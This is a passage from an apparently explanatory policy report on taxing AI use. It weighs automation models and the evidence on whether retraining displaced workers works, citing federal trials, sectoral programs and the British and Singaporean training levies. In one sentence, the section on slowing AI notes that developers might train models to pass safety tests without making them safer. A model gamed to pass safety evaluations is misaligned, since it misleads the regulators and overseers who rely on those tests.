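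The right tax would drop by half, to $9,450, if training and new jobs replaced 65 percent of displaced workers' lost pay instead of 30 percent. This is a good theoretical reason to spend the revenue on retraining, provided the retraining works. If displaced workers ended up earning 20 percent more than before, companies would automate too little, and the right policy in the model would be a subsidy of $5,400 per job. Falk and Tsoukalas think that is unlikely, because people displaced in the past have usually had large and lasting losses of income.

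In the basic model, company owners spend none of their profits at the ten companies. If they spent half, the companies would automate about 64 percent of jobs, only slightly less than the 67 percent in the basic model. More capable AI makes the problem worse because every company automates further to take customers from the others, but none gains any since they all do the same.

But the model covers only one industry in one period. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the problem arises only if displacement is faster and larger than it has been so far. They also warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, and suggest border charges like those proposed for carbon. That risk is much more serious with a tax of $18,900 per job than with a 3 percent levy.

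### What a flat tax can't tell apart

In the model, every use of AI replaces a worker. In practice, some uses replace workers and others assist them, and a flat token tax applies to both. Suppose an AI agent handles an entire insurance claim, using $2 of tokens and saving $20 of a clerk's time. A 3 percent tax adds 6 cents. Another clerk drafts a letter with 10 cents of tokens and saves $1 of time, and the tax adds 0.3 cents. Both taxes equal 0.3 percent of the value of the time saved, so the insurer has no new reason to prefer one use over the other.

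The tax would stop some automation that barely saves money, which Acemoglu would welcome. It would also stop some AI assistance that is only slightly useful, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

Congress could set a lower rate for AI that helps workers rather than replacing them. Faivre and Cen mention this kind of exemption but expect the dividing line to be hard to define. The same software can fall on either side, depending on how busy the insurer using it is. Developers could sort requests by whether the customer hands over a whole task, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did in their study of employment. But if the tax depended on that distinction, an insurer could have one clerk click "approve" on a thousand finished claims a day and report this as assistance.

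A government that wants to redirect AI could do more with the revenue than with the tax rate. If a levy raised $2 billion a year, a tenth of it, $200 million, would pay for research on tools for nurses, electricians or teachers. Officials would still have to judge which projects help workers, but they could review a few hundred grant applications instead of billions of requests to AI systems.

### Slowing AI on purpose

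People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe might see slower development as a benefit of the tax. More time would let researchers test models more thoroughly and governments write better rules. But a small revenue tax is a poor way to gain that time, because the tax would have to be about 1,200 percent to cancel a single year's fall in the cost of getting a given result from AI.

A tax on sales would only indirectly affect the training of ever more capable models, which is the main concern of many safety researchers. A developer could avoid the tax by keeping its most powerful model for its own use. A tax on the computing power used in training would affect training more directly, but a low rate still wouldn't delay it much. If a developer doubles its training budget every year, a 10 percent tax delays each new scale of model by about seven weeks.

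Faivre and Cen add that companies may treat a tax as the price of carrying on as before, even where the harm is irreversible, and they give unsafe AI development as an example. One option they discuss is a lower tax for systems that do well on safety tests. This would at least reward caution, though developers might train their models to pass the tests without making them much safer. A government needs the power to block the release of a model that is too dangerous, whatever tax the developer is willing to pay.

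## Whether retraining works well enough to justify the money

By the earlier estimate, a 3 percent levy could pay for about 250,000 short courses a year. How much they would help depends on the kind of course. In the largest American trial, ordinary government-funded training did not clearly raise earnings. A few programs that train people for one industry have raised earnings for years. But they choose their students carefully, and most of those students had little income before they enrolled.

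Displaced workers have a lot of earnings to regain. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, report that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the early 1980s were still earning about 25 percent less than expected five years later. For an insurance clerk who would have earned $60,000, a 25 percent loss would be $15,000 a year.

### The trial of ordinary federal training

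The Workforce Investment Act was the main federal job training law until 2014. Its successor, through which H.R. 10044 would distribute its training money, offers much the same services. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* describes a randomized trial of the earlier act's programs for adults and laid-off workers. The trial enrolled more than 35,000 people in 28 randomly chosen areas, mostly in 2012.

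Everyone in the trial could use basic services such as job listings. One group got only those, a second could also get individual help from staff, and a third could get staff help and government-funded training. Over the next 30 months, people offered the training earned no more than those offered staff help without training.

However, the offer didn't lead many more people to train. Half the people with access to government-funded training took a course, but so did 41 percent of those with staff help alone, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. If a course raised a graduate's pay by $1,000 a quarter, 9 more people in every 100 taking one would raise the group's average pay by only $90 a quarter, probably too little for the trial to detect. Mathematica calls the result inconclusive, though it thinks a benefit within 30 months is unlikely.

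The offer of training cost society about $5,000 per person over that period, mostly wages people didn't earn while they studied. The estimate is roughly half that when it uses official wage records instead of a survey. Mathematica calculates that the offer would eventually pay for itself if it raised average earnings by a little over $52 a quarter until retirement. In the last year of wage records, the gain was $105 to $199 a quarter, but it could easily have been due to chance.

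Only 41 percent of those who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it, and about one trainee in five dropped out of their course.

Individual help from staff did much better, raising earnings by $3,300 per person over three years according to wage records, or by $7,100 over 30 months according to the survey. It cost about $850 more per person than basic services, mostly for the extra training this group took. The $7,100 estimate is hard to believe because people in this group spent an average of only 27 more minutes with a counselor, but even $3,300 would be an excellent return on the extra $850.

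### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance gave people who lost jobs to foreign trade up to three years of training, with extended unemployment benefits while they studied. Congress let it lapse for newly displaced workers in 2022. An early evaluation found that after four years participants earned $3,000 a year less than similar people outside the program. In testimony, The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, calls that evaluation flawed, partly because participants could spend two of the four years in class.

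Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) has a better comparison group. Government investigators decided whether trade had caused a layoff, and some approved more cases than others, so workers with similar cases could get different decisions. The Census Bureau's version of the paper follows 300,000 workers and estimates that approval for retraining aid raised a worker's earnings by a total of $50,000 over ten years. By the end of the decade, the yearly gain had fallen to zero.

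An average of $5,000 a year for ten years is still a large gain, and Hyman credits the lasting part to training rather than the benefit payments. In the hardest-hit regions, approved workers were also more likely to change industries and move to places with better jobs. But a clerk who retrains at 40 may need to retrain again at 50, so a worker fund should budget for more than one course per career.

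Senator Kelly writes in *AI for America* that the program was underfunded and "too often failed workers," although the AI adjustment program he proposes would combine similar benefits and training.

### Why training for one industry does better

Sectoral training prepares people for specific jobs in one industry, and the organizations that run it work closely with employers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized evaluations with 6,465 participants. The costs in the table come from *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* (Hendra, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) and *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (Arnold Ventures, 2026), which is about Year Up despite its title.

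| Evaluation | Training | Cost per person | Early effect on earnings | Latest effect in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, four providers | 2 to 32 weeks; IT, health care, manufacturing, transportation, environmental cleanup | $5,200 to $6,700 | +14% in year 2 | +12% after about six years |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study, three programs | 2 to about 20 weeks; IT, health care, construction, manufacturing | Not given | +29% in year 2 | Not followed after year 2 |
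| Year Up | One year, half of it an internship; IT, business and finance | $28,290 | +39% in year 2 | +34% in year 5 |
| Project Quest | One to three years at a community college; health care | About $10,500, plus college costs | Slightly negative in years 1 and 2 | +15% in year 11 |

In the long run, people in these programs were not much more likely to have a job than the control group, but their jobs paid better. Two years after enrolling, people in WorkAdvance were in occupations that paid $4,789 a year more on average. One of its providers, St. Nick's Alliance in Brooklyn, placed many people in pest control and environmental cleanup. Those industries paid about the same as the other work these people could get, and their earnings hardly rose. The choice of industry seems to matter as much as the quality of the teaching.

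Public money may also fund training that employers would not. If an insurer spends $8,000 training a network technician, a competitor can hire the technician a year later and benefit from the training without paying for it. Every insurer therefore has a reason to train fewer people than the industry needs. Sectoral programs teach skills that many employers can use, and trainees usually earn a certificate those employers recognize.

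*Insights From Implementation Studies of Sectoral Training Programs* (2025), from the American Institutes for Research, found that twice as many programs with measurable gains as programs without them had asked employers which workers they needed. That doesn't prove that asking employers caused the gains, but it fits the weak results of the federal trial, where most trainees ended up outside the occupation they had studied for.

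The short course with the longest follow-up is run by Per Scholas, a Bronx nonprofit that teaches IT and took part in two of the four evaluations. According to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025), the 15-week course costs about $8,000 in today's money and raised earnings by a total of $42,000 over ten years. Governments would recover the cost if they collected a fifth of that gain in taxes. The gain was more than $5,000 a year in years seven and eight, then fell to about $2,500 in year nine and $2,000 in year ten. The last two figures are small enough to be chance, so it is unclear whether the benefit is ending.

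Year Up's gains have lasted better so far. In the seventh year, participants earned $8,251 (30 percent) more than the control group. Employers covered $16,700 of the cost by paying for interns. The program could lose some of that money if AI leads the same employers to hire fewer beginners.

### Who gets in, and how far the programs can grow

These trials measured the effect of training on people who had passed a screening. Depending on the provider, applicants had to show reading and math skills at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, pass a drug test, or attend interviews to assess their motivation. Per Scholas also turned away people who could easily have found a job without the program. MDRC's *How Per Scholas Uses Research-Practice Partnerships to Drive Innovative Program Improvement* notes a significant drop-off between application and enrollment. A fund open to every displaced worker would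 enroll many people who had not been screened this way.

A former insurance clerk would probably pass the tests, but might gain less than the trial participants did. In the first Per Scholas trial, participants had earned an average of $10,833 in the year before they enrolled. In the second, people offered training earned $40,928 in the seventh year. That was 14 percent more than the control group earned, but nearly a third less than the clerk's old salary of $60,000. A program can therefore be excellent value for people with low incomes without restoring a clerk's previous pay.

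Size is another limit. Per Scholas has trained just over 30,000 people in its history, according to America Forward's *Responding to a Rapidly-Changing Economy*. The 250,000 courses a levy could pay for each year would be about eight times that number. New providers also take time to become good. Hendra and colleagues report that some WorkAdvance providers needed more than a year to get every part of the program running. The two providers new to sectoral training had better results with people who enrolled later.

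More recent trials also suggest that the sectoral approach is easy to copy badly. Katz and colleagues describe an Illinois manufacturing program that raised earnings by 28 percent. They also describe three health care programs that offered six to eight months of training and had no detectable effect after three years. Participants in the health care programs got little more training than they would have otherwise, and it prepared them for lower-paid jobs than Project Quest did. If Congress expanded sectoral training quickly, many of the new courses would probably look more like the health care programs. Senator Warner's requirement that providers report how many trainees find work would at least help officials stop paying for the worst courses.

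### Retraining people whose jobs AI can do

None of those trials was about AI. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied 108,215 cases of federally funded training from 2012 to 2023. They matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only job search help. They also divided occupations into a more exposed half and a less exposed half, based on how much of the work AI could do.

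After training, people from the more exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches. This gain was about 25 percent smaller than that for people from less exposed occupations, but still large. Trainees who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained less, about $1,040 a quarter. In a revised version with data through 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to people moving into jobs that AI is less able to do.

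These results look much better than those of the randomized trial of the same federal programs, but the two don't necessarily conflict. As the earlier example showed, a gain of $1,000 a quarter per trainee could have gone unnoticed in that trial.

The newer estimates may still be too high. Caseworkers help decide who gets training, and they may pick people who would have done well anyway. Hyman and colleagues matched trainees with untrained people by age, education, previous occupation and other characteristics, and the two groups had similar earnings beforehand, but matching can't account for ambition. The main results include only people with earnings in every quarter studied, although adding the others changed little. They also cover just nine months after the program, which is too short to see whether the gains fade.

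The study also ranks occupations by how well people who leave them move into better-paid work that is more exposed to AI. By this measure, 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable," and legal occupations, which include paralegals, rank highest. The term sounds more reassuring than the finding is, because AI may also take over the more exposed job that a paralegal moves into.

A course can be worth paying for even if the new job doesn't last. One that costs $8,000 and raises pay by $5,000 a year covers its cost in about 19 months. A yearlong program that costs $40,000 and raises pay by $8,000 a year takes five years. Short courses are therefore safer when nobody knows how long an occupation will last.

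Some of the programs with the best results train people for work AI does well. Year Up trains people for office jobs in IT and finance. Per Scholas prepared people in 2011–2013 to be help desk technicians, whose work AI can now partly do. Nursing looks safer, but Project Quest needed one to three years to train people for jobs like it, and the shorter health care courses in the recent trials didn't raise earnings. The jobs that are safest from AI may require the longest training or pay the least.

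Per Scholas gives some reason for optimism. It taught computer repair in the 2000s and a wider range of IT skills in the 2010s, and trainees' earnings rose substantially in trials of both. A provider that talks to employers constantly can change its courses when the jobs change. No one knows how well that works when AI changes the jobs every few months.

### Training when there are no vacancies

Representative Casar objects to relying on training, arguing that it can't help people if nobody is hiring. Suppose 100 laid-off clerks compete for 30 jobs, and a fund trains 50 of them. If the trained clerks get 25 of the jobs and the others get five, a trial would make training look very successful, because 50 percent of the trainees would have jobs, compared with 10 percent of the rest. But 30 clerks would have jobs with or without the training.

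Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment with job search help for young people, in which much of the participants' gain came at the expense of other jobseekers where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Hyman and colleagues likewise found that the gains from federal training came mostly in years when employers were struggling to fill jobs.

A review of more than 200 evaluations suggests that employment programs work better when unemployment is high. But most evaluations compare participants with other jobseekers, so they can make a program look effective even if it only changes who gets the available jobs.

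Casar's objection therefore holds under the mass unemployment he fears, but it is much weaker when employers can't find enough qualified people. If a hospital can't fill ten nursing posts, training ten nurses puts ten more people in work without taking a job from anyone else. In a deep slump, Casar would adjust the tax rate so that public jobs appeared as fast as AI eliminated others. He compares this to the government's quarterly adjustment of the fee on telephone companies that pays for poorer households' phone service. Some of the public jobs would still require training, since a clerk can't start work in a clinic without it.

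### What else the money could buy

The table compares training with other uses of the money. Some costs come from actual programs and others from earlier examples, and they are in prices from different years, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Use | Cost per person | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Individual staff help | About $850 more than basic services | $3,300 to $7,100 in extra earnings over about three years |
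| Short IT course at Per Scholas | $8,000 | $42,000 in extra earnings over ten years |
| Wage insurance for trade-displaced workers | Up to $10,000 over two years | Faster return to work |
| Another 26 weeks of benefits at $500 a week | $13,000 | More income, but usually a longer job search |
| Cash of $1,000 a month | $12,000 a year | More income and slightly less paid work |
| Public job for a year | $31,200 in wages | A job for that year, with little effect on later employment |

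Trade Adjustment Assistance included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over, which paid half the difference between the old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000 over two years. Economists compared workers just above the age cutoff with those just below it. The eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years. The resulting increase in tax revenue and drop in benefit payments roughly covered the program's cost.

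Wage insurance is one of the better uses of the money while jobs are available. It gives people a reason to accept a lower-paid job quickly instead of waiting for a better one that may never come. It does nothing for someone who can't find any job, or for a graduate still looking for a first job.

Longer unemployment benefits don't raise earnings much in the long run, but they can make training possible. A clerk who takes a 15-week full-time course under Kelly's plan would receive about $13,000 in benefits over those weeks, more than the course costs. Without that income, the clerk might have to drop out and take the first job available. This is why Equitable Growth's recommendation that compensation and adjustment "go hand in hand" is sensible.

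Public jobs are the most expensive option per person, but they also produce something, such as child care or repaired schools. Studies of past programs, mostly in Europe, generally found that participants were no more likely to have an ordinary job afterward. That is a serious weakness if the public job is meant to lead to a private one, but it matters less under Casar's bill, which gives priority to permanent positions.

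Cash is the simplest form of help to deliver. In a large American experiment, researchers gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than people who received $50 a month. This effect is small, and it wouldn't be a problem if AI had left too few jobs for everyone. But cash alone doesn't qualify anyone for a new occupation.

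Individual help from staff is the cheapest option listed and should probably come first. At today's prices it would cost roughly $1,200 per person, or about $1.1 billion a year for the nearly 900,000 people who lose long-held jobs. A $2 billion fund would have enough left for more than 110,000 short courses, and counselors could advise people on which ones to take.

### What happened to training levies in Britain and Singapore

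Some countries already tax employers to pay for training, for reasons unrelated to AI. Since 2017, British employers with payrolls above £3 million have paid an apprenticeship levy of 0.5 percent of payroll, minus a £15,000 allowance. A company with a £10 million payroll pays £35,000 a year. In England, the original rules gave the company two years to spend that money on apprenticeships before losing it.

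The levy did not increase the number of apprentices. About 495,000 people started apprenticeships in England in the school year before it took full effect, compared with about 340,000 in 2023–24. Higher-level apprenticeships roughly tripled, while those for beginners fell sharply. Many companies used the money to train existing employees, including managers, because they would otherwise have lost it. Someone without a job could benefit only if an employer hired them as an apprentice.

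Much of the money from the UK's apprenticeship levy never reached England's apprenticeship budget. The levy raised about £3.9 billion across the UK in 2023–24, while England's budget was about £2.5 billion. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland received roughly £500 million, and the Treasury kept the remaining £900 million or so. The levy also replaced general tax revenue, which had paid for apprenticeships before 2017.

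The government has since begun turning the levy into a broader growth and skills levy. Employers can use it for some shorter courses, and it no longer pays for new master's-level apprenticeships for most people over 21. These changes should direct more of the money to beginners, but they don't guarantee that everything the levy raises will go to training.

Singapore has had a skills levy since 1979. Employers pay 0.25 percent of each worker's monthly pay, up to S$11.25, into a fund that subsidizes courses. That comes to at most S$135 a year per worker, far too little for a long course. The government adds a great deal from its general budget, including S$4,000 in training credit for every citizen aged 40 or over. Singapore's extensive training system is therefore weak evidence of what a levy can achieve alone.

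Public money can also replace money people would have spent on their own training. In the Workforce Investment Act trial, the offer of government-funded training raised public spending on courses by $299 per person, but trainees spent $335 less of their own money. Total spending on training hardly changed, so the offer paid for less extra training than the increase in public spending suggests. It still helped people who had just lost a salary.

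An American worker fund could have both problems. Kelly's original roadmap would protect the money from annual budget votes, a protection that supporters of the British levy might want. But it also suggests starting the fund partly with money from existing federal programs that are "no longer relevant or useful." If those programs help workers, part of the fund would not be new money for workers.

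In the year that began in July 2015, the federal training programs for adults and laid-off workers had a budget of about $2 billion. If their budget is still that size, a $2 billion levy would double it, provided Congress didn't cut the existing funding. A law could allow the levy's revenue to be spent only in years when Congress keeps existing training budgets at their previous level, adjusted for inflation. A later Congress could repeal that rule, but it would have to do so openly.
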